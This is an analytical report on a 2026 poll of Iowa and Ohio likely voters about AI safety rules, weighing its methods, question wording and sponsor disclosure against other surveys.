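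Some groups also respond more readily than others. The Argument's *How our surveys work* gives the example of 2020, when Democrats answered surveys at a much higher rate than Republicans. A pollster can give more weight to the Republicans who respond, but they may not think like the Republicans who don't.

Suppose a fifth of the electorate never answers polls, and only half of that group supports government testing, compared with 85% of everyone else. The poll would show 85% support when the true figure was 78%. That seven-point error is larger than a typical margin of error, though a large majority would still support testing.

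### Who counted as a likely voter

Inquire's rule for choosing likely voters could also shift the results, but Stanciuc does not describe it. Such rules can exclude a large part of a sample. In a February survey in Missouri, SLU/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,448 registered voters to get 900 likely voters.

Pollsters can't rely on people to report accurately whether they voted. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that in an online survey fielded just after the 2024 election, 84% of people who said they were registered also said they had voted. A survey that checked voting records gave a better estimate of about 77%.

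If Inquire misjudged who was likely to vote, its sample could include too many or too few Republicans, but this would have a limited effect on the main result. If Republicans were 40% of the Iowa sample and half of them chose safety measures, about 78% of everyone else must have chosen them to produce the overall 67%. Raising the Republican share to half would lower the total to 64%. This estimate assumes that the figure for Republicans and the overall total come from the same question, and that the additional Republicans would have answered like those already in the sample.

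### Fake respondents and AI-generated answers

Opt-in panels have a further problem with people who click through surveys for the money. Mercer, a methodologist at Pew Research Center, tested for them in a sample of 11,114 American adults. The survey asked about things that practically nobody could truthfully claim to have done:

- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media site that does not exist.
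- 9% said they had received money in 2023 from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920.
- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built.

Eighteen percent gave at least one of these answers. These respondents tend to say yes to any question, so they could inflate support for a list of proposals. In Mercer's full sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. The figure fell to 1% after he removed everyone who had failed a trap question.

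Political pollsters often check respondents against a voter file, a database of registered voters. In Mercer's test, this made the result worse, raising the 7% to 12%. About half the sample refused to give a name and address, and those people were mostly genuine. Many of the fake respondents gave details that matched a real voter, perhaps by using someone else's.

Removing fake respondents made at least one result less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, although Trump had won 50%. Screening with trap questions put Harris ahead by three points, and screening by voter-file matching put her ahead by seven. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and fake respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had hidden this.

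Even a high rate of fake respondents would not have produced Inquire's majorities. If 18% of its respondents were fake and all of them said yes, a measure with 73% support would still have 67% among the genuine ones. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its vice president, Courtney Kennedy, is also fairly reassuring on this kind of question. Kennedy says opt-in polls can come close to random samples when they measure all adults' opinion on a topic, but do much worse with young adults and rare behaviour.

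AI could make survey fraud cheaper. Kennedy describes someone who makes $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts, each of which completes 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey. A panel that recruits people at random by post and invites them to fewer than two surveys a month would pay the same person about $22.

The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent he built could answer survey questions like a person. He argued that a coherent answer is no longer proof that a human wrote it. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) includes the abstract.

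Researchers disagree about whether such agents are common in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and past answers. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test his claims. One of them works for the panel company Prolific, and the lead author used to advise it.

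Prolific also paid for the most direct measurement, a study of 13 companies that supply survey respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies as probably not written by a human. They flagged about 16% of 400 responses from the other company, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest and that outsiders could not examine its detection tool.

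The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks people who answer badly are a bigger problem than AI, though he would not predict even a couple of months ahead. His view of the present has some independent support. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey fraud, in which people exchange tips on getting into surveys and buy worker identification numbers. If Inquire bought panel responses, people cheating for money were probably a greater risk than AI in October 2026.

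### What the disclosure code asks for

AAPOR's members pledge to follow its code, and the association expects all other pollsters to follow it too. Members should release most of the details below with the results. They should release the unweighted number of people in each subgroup within 30 days of a request.

| What AAPOR asks for | What Stanciuc reports about Inquire's poll |
|---|---|
| Who conducted the poll | Inquire |
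| The sponsor, and the original source of the money if different | The memo does not name who paid |
| Dates and number of interviews | 19 to 22 October; 501 in Iowa and 504 in Ohio |
| The population and the rules that define it | Likely voters; no rule given |
| Exact question wording | Paraphrases |
| Source of the sample, and whether it was random or opt-in | Not given |
| How people took the survey | Not given |
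| Margin of error, and whether it includes the design effect | 4.4 points; no statement about the design effect |
| How the pollster weighted the answers | Not given |
| Checks for careless, duplicate or automated responses | Not given |
| Number of people in each subgroup | Not given |

Journalists often leave out technical details, so most of these gaps do not show that Inquire withheld anything. The sponsor is the exception, because Stanciuc reports that the memo itself does not name it.

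Disclosure mattered that autumn because two polling firms had admitted making up data. In August, one confessed to faking poll results in two prominent races, according to Rothschild (2026) in *Synthetic everything is warping America*, an Axios report. On 20 October, while Inquire was interviewing voters, Wedgewood Polls also admitted fabricating data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) recounts that the poll-averaging site FiftyPlusOne had examined raw data from Wedgewood and asked it to comment. Several major poll trackers had already used Wedgewood's numbers, and one of them, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 of its polls. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication on 21 October.

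Nothing suggests that Inquire invented its results, and other pollsters have also found high support for AI safety rules. But to check a poll properly, outsiders need the questionnaire, the weights and, ideally, the individual answers.

### The sponsor and the Republican pollster

AAPOR tells its members to keep any promise of confidentiality they make to a client, and to explain the disclosure rules to any client whose results they will publish. A client who wants to stay anonymous can keep the results private, but publishing them without naming the client falls short of the code. If Inquire paid for the poll itself, perhaps to attract business from candidates, one sentence in the memo saying so would have met this requirement.

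Evidence about sponsored polls comes mostly from elections, where polls can be checked against the result. In *When Internal Polls Mislead* (2012), Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, found that the polls campaigns chose to release tended to be biased toward their candidates by several points. A campaign can produce this pattern without dishonest interviewing by taking several polls and publishing the most favorable one. With samples of about 500, the most favorable of four honest polls would overstate support by a little over two points on average.

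Choosing among polls in this way could not turn an even split into 85% support for government testing. A sponsor of an issue poll has more influence over which proposals appear and how the questions describe them. No election will measure support for parental controls on AI, so nobody can correct for a sponsor's influence the way forecasters do with campaign polls.

Rob Schmidt's Republican affiliation is some reason to trust the results. The Trump administration opposed many state AI laws, so a Republican firm had no obvious partisan reason to find that voters wanted more rules. A Republican pollster also depends on understanding Republican voters. If the firm's usual practices led it to sample too many Republicans, the poll would probably understate the overall preference for safety measures.

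But a polling firm works for its client as well as its party. A group that wanted to persuade Republican senators to support AI rules would have good reason to hire a Republican pollster, because those senators would be less likely to dismiss the results. Such a group would want candidates to hear the memo's advice, though a pollster with no client might also give that advice after finding support this high. Knowing the sponsor's name would help readers judge how skeptical to be of the choice of proposals and the wording of the questions.

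## Would other wording have produced other answers?

Other wording would probably have lowered many of Inquire's percentages, some by 15 points or more, without turning most voters against the measures. Eight months earlier, another pollster gave likely voters in Iowa and Ohio arguments on both sides and let them answer "not sure". In that poll, 70% in Iowa and 74% in Ohio supported safety tests before release, compared with 85% and 87% in Inquire's. Only 50% in Iowa supported export controls.

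Stanciuc paraphrases Inquire's questions, so the words that voters actually read or heard may have been more balanced than her summary suggests, or less.

### How a question changes its answer

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a classic experiment from the 1970s in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They put one of three questions to randomly chosen parts of a national sample:

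- Some people heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% agreed.
- Others heard that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed.
- The rest had to choose between the two. Individuals got 46% and social conditions 54%.

The first two statements contradict each other, so the shares who agreed should add up to about 100%. They add up to 117%, which suggests that about a sixth of people would have agreed with either one. This is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or proposal regardless of its content. Some people agree to be polite, and others because they have no firm view and agreeing is quick. In this experiment, acquiescence was enough to turn a minority opinion into a majority.

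Neither acquiescence alone nor fake respondents can explain majorities as large as Inquire's. Support also ranged from 73% to 94% across the measures, so respondents were distinguishing between them.

Leaving out a proposal's drawbacks can matter more. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Stanciuc's account names six measures without mentioning a drawback to any of them. Testing can delay a useful product, and a ban on chatbot relationships with minors may require adults to prove their age, but voters who hear only the proposal have to think of these drawbacks themselves.

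Approving and disapproving words also affect the answers. Inquire's question about the AI race described the safety measures as "reasonable", and few people would oppose reasonable measures. The word lets each voter imagine the rules he or she would like, whether a label on a chatbot or a federal licence for new models. The drawback in the question was also mild, since it said only that the United States would not *always* be first. A question about strict rules that let China take the lead would have been a harder test of support. "Most dangerous" and "enemy" have a similar effect in the top-ranked measure.

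The choice of verb can also change answers. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg reported that 54% of Americans with an opinion wanted the country to forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% said it should not allow them. The two policies have the same effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Stanciuc describes Inquire's two least popular measures as bans, one on chatbot relationships with minors and the other on self-harm instructions. If Inquire used the word "ban", it may have lowered support for those measures by a few points.

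Some people answer poll questions even when they have no opinion. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave a view on it (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). An explicit "not sure" option makes it easier for such people not to give a view. Inquire may have offered one, since 9% of Iowans and 7% of Ohioans took neither side on the AI race. But a pollster can instead record "don't know" only when someone volunteers it, which usually produces far fewer such answers.

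A forced choice makes a respondent pick between two positions. This reduces acquiescence because there is no single statement to agree with, and the second position can remind people of what they would give up. But the result depends heavily on which alternative the pollster picks. A forced choice also measures which position people would put first, and someone who picks one may still want the other.

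### Keeping AI from enemies, asked three ways

In February 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with Senate races. AIPI's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) gives the full wording and the results for each state, including 523 people in Iowa and 557 in Ohio. Two of the questions are similar to Inquire's most popular measure.

One question was about export controls that would limit sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Voters read that supporters expect the controls to protect national security and stop adversaries from using American technology against the United States. They also read that critics expect the controls to hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries.

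The other was a forced choice between two goals. Voters could give priority to keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or to giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public.

| Question | Iowa | Ohio | Not sure (Iowa, Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire: keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% | Not reported |
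| AIPI: put keeping AI from enemies ahead of freedom to innovate | 69% | 70% | 15%, 16% |
| AIPI: support export controls on AI | 50% | 58% | 35%, 30% |

Wording explains only part of the 44-point difference between the top and bottom rows in Iowa. Inquire named a goal that nearly everyone shares, keeping dangerous technology from an enemy. Export controls are one policy for reaching that goal, and a person can share the goal but doubt that the policy works. The February survey found such people by asking the same sample both questions. At least 19% of the Iowans and at least 12% of the Ohioans gave priority to keeping AI from enemies but did not support export controls.

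The "not sure" option cannot explain the whole difference either. In Iowa, 14% opposed export controls. If every unsure Iowan had supported them, support would have reached about 86%, eight points below Inquire's figure. The same calculation for Ohio gives 88%, five points below.

The middle question also uses the word "enemies" but has a lower figure, so loaded language alone is not enough to produce 94%. The lower figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Inquire's supporters would change their minds, because a voter who put innovation first could still want to keep the most dangerous systems away from China.

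The institute gives the February figures a margin of error of 2.1 points for all eight states together. With the same weighting, the margin for Iowa or Ohio alone would be about 6 points. Opinion could also have moved between February and October. In June, AIPI asked a national sample the same export-control question and reported 64% support, compared with 55% across the eight states in February. Most of that rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure, from 33% to 19%. Among people who took a side, about four in five supported the controls both times.

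### Testing and the voters who were not sure

The comparison on testing is closer because both pollsters described a policy. The AI Policy Institute asked about a bill that would require companies building the most powerful AI to run safety tests before release. Opponents argued that it would slow innovation and give government too much control. In Iowa, 70% supported the bill, 8% opposed it and 22% were not sure. In Ohio, the figures were 74%, 9% and 18%.

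Here the unsure voters could explain the whole difference from Inquire's 85% and 87%. If they split in the same proportions as everyone else, support would be 90% in Iowa and 89% in Ohio. If they split evenly, it would be 81% and 83%. Inquire's figures fall between these estimates in both states.

The two figures describe the same opinion, but a senator would use them differently. Inquire's is a better guide to how people would answer if they had to take a side, as in a referendum. AIPI's shows that about a fifth of voters were undecided, and a campaign against testing could try to persuade them.

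### Agreeing with a statement and supporting a policy

The February survey also asked voters whether they agreed with four statements about AI, without giving any opposing argument. One was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Another was that "we have to worry about losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure its rules address this. That statement combines two claims, that the risk is worrying and that Congress should act on it, so a voter who agrees with only one of them can't answer accurately.

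The table lists those statements first, then the policies voters judged after reading both sides' arguments. Each cell shows the percentages for, against and not sure.

| AIPI question, February 2026 | Arguments given | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" | No | 87 / 4 / 9 | 91 / 1 / 8 |
| No AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it | No | 85 / 10 / 5 | 81 / 7 / 12 |
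| Congress should address the risk of losing control | No | 82 / 8 / 10 | 85 / 3 / 13 |
| Treat catastrophic AI risks as seriously as nuclear security | No | 61 / 15 / 24 | 68 / 12 / 20 |
| Required safety tests before release | Yes | 70 / 8 / 22 | 74 / 9 / 18 |
| Right to human review of important AI decisions | Yes | 68 / 10 / 22 | 68 / 11 / 21 |
| Required cybersecurity for powerful models | Yes | 67 / 6 / 26 | 72 / 7 / 21 |
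| Company liability for serious harm | Yes | 63 / 12 / 25 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Export controls | Yes | 50 / 14 / 35 | 58 / 12 / 30 |
| Less liability for companies that test voluntarily | Yes | 50 / 22 / 28 | 54 / 20 / 26 |
| Make CAISI permanent by law | Yes | 44 / 18 / 38 | 47 / 16 / 37 |

Three of the four statements got more than 80% agreement in both states, while none of the policies reached 75%. Part of that difference must come from the subject matter. An off switch sounds like common sense, while a law to authorise a testing office that few people have heard of takes some thought. The comparison with nuclear security was also a statement, a format that is easier to agree with, but it got only 61% in Iowa, so people evidently consider what a statement means before they agree with it.

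The cybersecurity result is relevant to the previous comparison because that rule was also a way to keep AI from enemies. Its stated purpose was to prevent foreign governments from obtaining American AI, and in Iowa it had 17 points more support than export controls. Voters may be more willing to support securing a model than restricting trade. The critics' arguments may also have mattered. Against the cybersecurity rule, they mentioned compliance costs and slower development, while against export controls they suggested that the policy could backfire by helping foreign competitors.

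Inquire's list of measures, as Stanciuc presents it, looks more like the top part of the table than the bottom.

### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for the same policy varied with the alternative AIPI offered voters. When the alternative was no regulation, 60% of Iowans and 66% of Ohioans chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems until research proves it safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 22% of Iowans and 25% of Ohioans chose the ban.

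A campaigner could therefore use the same survey to claim that three in five Iowans want to stop the development of more powerful AI, or that barely one in five do. The higher figure mostly reflects dislike of having no rules. In Iowa, the standards got 83% when the alternative was no regulation and 61% when it was the ban.

The June survey found the same thing for data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose to keep new data centres out of their community, while 21% chose to allow them with no AI-specific rules. When the other option was to allow data centres with guardrails on the AI, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails option. The ban was worded identically in both questions. The guardrails included safety and transparency rules but also job protections such as worker retraining, so some people may have chosen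 that option for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

A third question left out the ban, and respondents preferred regulated data centres to unregulated ones by 73% to 6%. The institute takes this to mean that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data centre with guardrails. But respondents who wanted no data centre could choose only the regulated one or "not sure". When a ban was an option, Democrats split evenly between it and regulated data centres, at 44% each, according to AIPI. Republicans still preferred regulated data centres by 54% to 29%.

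On preemption, three versions of the question gave three different pictures:

- In February voters chose between letting states set their own AI regulations and not allowing states to regulate AI. In both Iowa and Ohio, 42% sided with the states and 29% were against letting them regulate.
- The same people then chose between state rules alongside federal ones and a system in which only the federal government regulates and its law overrides state law. Support for the federal side was 36% in Iowa and 37% in Ohio, while support for the states hardly changed.
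- In June a national sample could also choose to let states regulate until Congress passes a law. Half did so, while 20% would simply let states set their own rules and 16% would bar them from regulating.

The first two versions produced different answers because people are more willing to stop states from making rules if someone else will make them. The June version is harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, now or permanently. A supporter of preemption could instead add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% think states should have no role once Congress has acted. Both sums are correct, but the question doesn't establish what the 50% would want after a federal law passed. It also doesn't specify how strict that law would be.

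### Eight questions about oversight

The June survey had 1,007 respondents nationwide and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ran from 59% to 78%:

| Oversight option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Required safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% to 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% |
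| Formal review, compared to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Formal safety review process | Oppose | 65% to 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% |
| National security testing by government experts | Oppose | 59% to 23% |

The highest figure came from the question that set the standards against the weakest alternative, "no regulation," under which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI companies would face no new rules. Few politicians defend that position. The standards would explicitly prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control.

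Oddly, the least popular item was the mildest one, the tests that government experts were already running with companies' cooperation. A bill that would make testing compulsory was 12 points more popular, possibly because companies would do the testing under the bill, while the other question described testing by the federal government. That distinction matters for Inquire's measure, which also involved government testing.

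Democrats in particular may have been thinking of the Trump administration. Fewer Democrats than Republicans supported the government's national security testing (56% to 65%), but the two parties supported a formal review process at nearly the same rate (64% and 66%). A national poll under a Democratic president might find less support for the testing among Republicans than among Democrats.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. In the published list, the question about government experts is the first about AI, and the one about the bill comes 20 questions later. By then voters had read repeatedly about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control.

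These eight results are less comparable to Schuman and Presser's experiment because the questions differ in substance as well as wording, and the same people apparently answered all of them. The institute mentions using split samples, in which different people get different versions, but its toplines list no smaller subsample for any of these items. Someone who has just chosen required review may choose safety review again to stay consistent. This could make the range of 59% to 78% narrower than separate polls would find.

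### Who wrote AIPI's questions

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which designed the questionnaires, is not neutral about regulation. It describes its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, works to build support for a policy agenda on advanced AI.

The institute published every question, so outsiders can judge them, and some are open to criticism. In the June survey, it told voters that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" before asking whether they agreed that Congress should address the risk. Yet it describes its method as balanced and free of items that push an advocate's view. When its questions include arguments for and against, the supporters' arguments always come first, and the critics' arguments are mostly about slower innovation and too much government.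 No question includes an estimate of what a rule would cost or an example of a useful product that might arrive a year late.

The institute's summary is also more favourable in places than the data. One chart has the heading "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but elsewhere the institute reports that 61% of Republicans support government-led standards and 49% support coordinating with allies on standards.

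The institute points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and YouGov got similar results. This is evidence that the institute's panel is sound, but YouGov used identical wording, so any effect of the wording would have appeared in both surveys.

AIPI wants more regulation, so it had no reason to write questions that would lower support. Its February figure for testing was still 15 points below Inquire's in Iowa and 13 below in Ohio.

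### Which part of the Inquire result is robust

If Inquire had worded its testing question differently, it would very likely still have found many more Iowans and Ohioans in favour than opposed. In every row of the February table, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both states, including on the policies where voters had just read an argument against.

The exact level of support is sensitive to wording, and for some proposals different wording could even remove the majority. Support for testing may be 59%, 70% or 85%, depending on who does the testing, what the opposing argument is and whether people can say they are unsure. Claims about the size of a majority, or about one measure being ten points more popular than another, need the full question beside them.

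AIPI's surveys cannot show how much the chatbot results depend on wording, because neither included questions about parental controls, disclosure, relationships with minors or self-harm instructions. Those measures are easier to picture than export controls, so fewer voters might be unsure about them. A question can also easily leave out their main drawbacks, such as age checks for adults.

Inquire could have measured the effect by giving half its sample in each state a version with a stated cost and a "not sure" option. With about 250 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be at most about 9 points before weighting. A gap as large as the 15 points between Inquire's and AIPI's results on testing in Iowa would have shown up clearly.

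## Do other polls of Iowa, Ohio and the country agree?

Other pollsters also found large majorities for AI safety rules, mostly about 70% to 86% on questions similar to Inquire's. In May and June 2026, 80% of Iowans and 76% of Ohioans told the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation that new AI programs should first have to pass a government-designed test. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Support was lower when pollsters asked whether AI was regulated too little. In a June poll for the news site The Center Square, 45% of registered voters thought it was.

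### The University of Maryland survey

The Maryland researchers interviewed 2,000 adults in Iowa and 600 in Ohio between 27 May and 23 June. Of the panel members they invited, 8% took part in Iowa and 9% in Ohio. The AI Policy Institute also polled both states, but it promotes oversight of AI, so the Maryland survey is the closest independent check on Inquire.

The researchers used trap questions to remove fake respondents and had to weight the Iowa sample heavily. The weights ranged from 0.06 to 6.65, so one respondent's answers could count more than 100 times as much as another's. The margin of error was 2.9 points in Iowa and 4.6 in Ohio.

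The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people or events, made with AI.

| Proposal | Iowa | Iowa Republicans / Democrats | Ohio | Ohio Republicans / Democrats | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI programs must first pass a government-designed test | 80 | 81 / 82 | 76 | 78 / 80 | 78 |
| Government may audit AI programs already in use | 70 | 70 / 74 | 67 | 74 / 65 | 74 |
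| Deepfakes shown to the public must have a label | 87 | 88 / 90 | 87 | 90 / 88 | 86 |
| Political campaigns may not use deepfakes in advertisements | 84 | 85 / 85 | 86 | 87 / 88 | 82 |
| New federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 80 | 80 / 85 | 81 | 78 / 87 | 80 |
| International treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 79 | 80 / 82 | 76 | 74 / 80 | 77 |
| International treaty against weapons that fire without a direct human command | 79 | 79 / 84 | 79 | 79 / 83 | 79 |

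Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers. The widest gaps in either state were nine points, both in Ohio, where Democrats were more supportive of a new agency and Republicans were more supportive of audits. The gap on audits may be chance, because each party made up only part of a sample of 600 and Iowa's Democrats were slightly more supportive of audits than its Republicans. Independents were the least supportive group in the national survey, but 67% of them wanted the test for new programs and 63% wanted the treaty on large-scale AI.

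### How far it supports Inquire's result

The Maryland researchers asked about a different kind of AI than Inquire did, so their 80% and 76% for a government-designed test are less comparable to Inquire's 85% and 87% for government safety testing than they look. They introduced the question with programs that make important decisions about people, such as decisions on health insurance claims, loan applications and hiring. The test was meant to ensure that these programs follow regulations, protect people's data and avoid unintended bias.

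Someone who fears that software will wrongly deny an insurance claim has a good reason to support that test, but may have no opinion on whether federal officials should check a new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. Both results show a willingness to let the government examine AI before people use it.

The Maryland survey also asked respondents to choose "favor" or "oppose", and no more than 2% in either state refused or said they didn't know. In that survey, 19% of Iowans and 23% of Ohioans opposed the test. In AIPI's February survey, about a fifth of likely voters in each state were not sure about required safety tests, and fewer than one in ten opposed them. The comparison is rough because the questions were about different tests, but it suggests that some undecided people choose "oppose" when they have to pick a side.

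The choice of proposals made agreement between the parties likely. The researchers picked policies that had already won support from both parties in their earlier national surveys (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). In those surveys, people read a briefing and weighed arguments for and against each policy, so they had considered some criticism of the policies they supported. However, the briefing dwelt on AI's failures. People read that some programs had violated regulations without being told to, given incorrect information or treated some groups unfairly (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

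The survey is therefore good evidence that support for these seven proposals extends to Iowa and Ohio. It can't show how people there feel about AI regulation in general, because the researchers left out proposals already known to divide the parties.

### Two university polls in Ohio

King and Gavazzi's research centre at Ohio State University surveyed 501 Ohio adults online from 14 April to 12 May (*Ohioans don't want AI to control us*, 2026). Of these, 71% said the government should regulate AI to prevent harm even if this slows innovation. Slightly more, 80%, agreed that state and federal governments should regulate technology companies to ensure "minimal safety procedures", a statement that included no drawback.

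These Ohioans wanted rules for AI even though many of them used and trusted it. Three-quarters used it at least weekly, and 60% or more had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in its safety in areas such as health and financial recommendations. Many had been to college, so the sample may have overrepresented AI enthusiasts. King and Gavazzi also found that people who called themselves extremely liberal and extremely conservative were about equally likely to favour regulation at the expense of innovation, at around 77%. The sample of 501 can't have included many people at either extreme, so that figure is very approximate.

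The other poll was closer to Inquire's in time and population. Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026), conducted with the polling firm YouGov, surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Ohio from 1 to 10 September. It found that 78% favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres until more information about their effects is available. Ohioans' objections had a lot to do with electricity bills, the environment and the quality of life nearby, so we can infer little from this about their views on testing or chatbots. But it does show that most of the state's likely voters were ready to accept a restriction on the AI industry much blunter than most of Inquire's measures.

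### National polls in the autumn

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll published the national result most like Inquire's. It found that 86% of adults wanted AI developers to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this made development slower, and 9% were opposed. It also found that 74% thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 17% thought it somewhat important.

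For the Quinnipiac University Poll, live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. People can't sign up for it to earn money, so the kind of fake respondents found in opt-in panels can't explain its 86% figure.

There is evidence that support drops when a question mentions a drawback, but Quinnipiac mentioned slower development and still found as much support as Inquire did. This may be because most respondents saw slower development as a benefit of the standards. In the same poll, 30% said that AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said that they should slow down. A drawback that more respondents cared about, such as higher prices or government control of what they may use, would have been a harder test of support. The word "independent" may also have helped, since people who distrust both the government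 and the companies could imagine somebody else in charge.

AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults directly about the pace of AI from 24 to 28 September. They were drawn from a panel that NORC at the University of Chicago recruits at random, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

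Majorities had held that view since at least the start of the year:

- In January, 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.
- In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
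- In May, 71% thought development was too fast, according to YouGov (2026).

The questions differ slightly between polls, so the rise and fall in the results may not reflect a change in opinion. But the warnings about AI that were widely reported in September did not create this majority. Someone may also think that AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular law, for example because they doubt that Congress can do anything useful about it.

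AP-NORC came closer to Inquire's subject when it asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, AP reported, and about half thought the same of promoting innovation. People rated each goal separately, so they could call both important.

AP-NORC and Inquire got quite different answers about trust in the parties. In Ohio, 82% of Inquire's respondents picked one of the two parties. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's national poll, 21% picked Republicans, 23% picked Democrats, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. Many of Inquire's respondents might also have picked "neither" if the firm had offered it.

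Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos ran two relevant national polls that autumn. In the first, which ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). More than half said that slowing AI development would be good (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026).

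The second poll covered registered voters and ended on 5 October, two weeks before Inquire began. It found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Of all voters, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. The poll also found that 62% were worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Chinese-language report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

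### The Fox News poll in May

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, picked at random from a national voter file and surveyed from 15 to 18 May. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run Fox News's polls. In this one, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When they had to choose what regulation should put first, 80% picked protecting the public interest and 19% picked promoting innovation. Republicans (77%) chose the public interest nearly as often as Democrats (83%).

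The wording "the public interest" describes one side of the choice favorably, so 80% is probably near the most support such a question can get. The age figures are more useful for judging Inquire's poll. Among voters aged 65 and over, 88% put the public interest first, compared with 66% of those under 30. Midterm voters tend to be older than adults overall, so a poll of likely voters should find somewhat more support than a poll of all adults. The effect is small. If the share of voters aged 65 and over were ten percentage points higher and the share under 30 ten points lower, support would rise by about two points.

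Another Fox question suggests that the support for a treaty in the Maryland survey may be fragile. Fox asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, and six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently. Yet 78% of Republicans in the national Maryland survey favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The Maryland researchers described the treaty without offering an alternative, and many Republicans who favoured it would probably have preferred American rules if given the choice.

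### Where support was weaker

The Center Square's 45% is the lowest figure for more regulation in any of these polls. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for the site from 1 to 4 June and asked whether there was too little government regulation of AI, too much or about the right amount. Besides the 45% who said too little, 23% said about the right amount, 13% said too much and the remaining 19% gave none of those answers.

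A similar question produced a much higher figure a few months earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much, while only 1% were not sure. About half of the gap between the two polls is because fewer people were undecided in the Annenberg survey. Among people who gave one of the three answers, about 66% wanted more regulation in the Annenberg survey and about 56% in the other poll.

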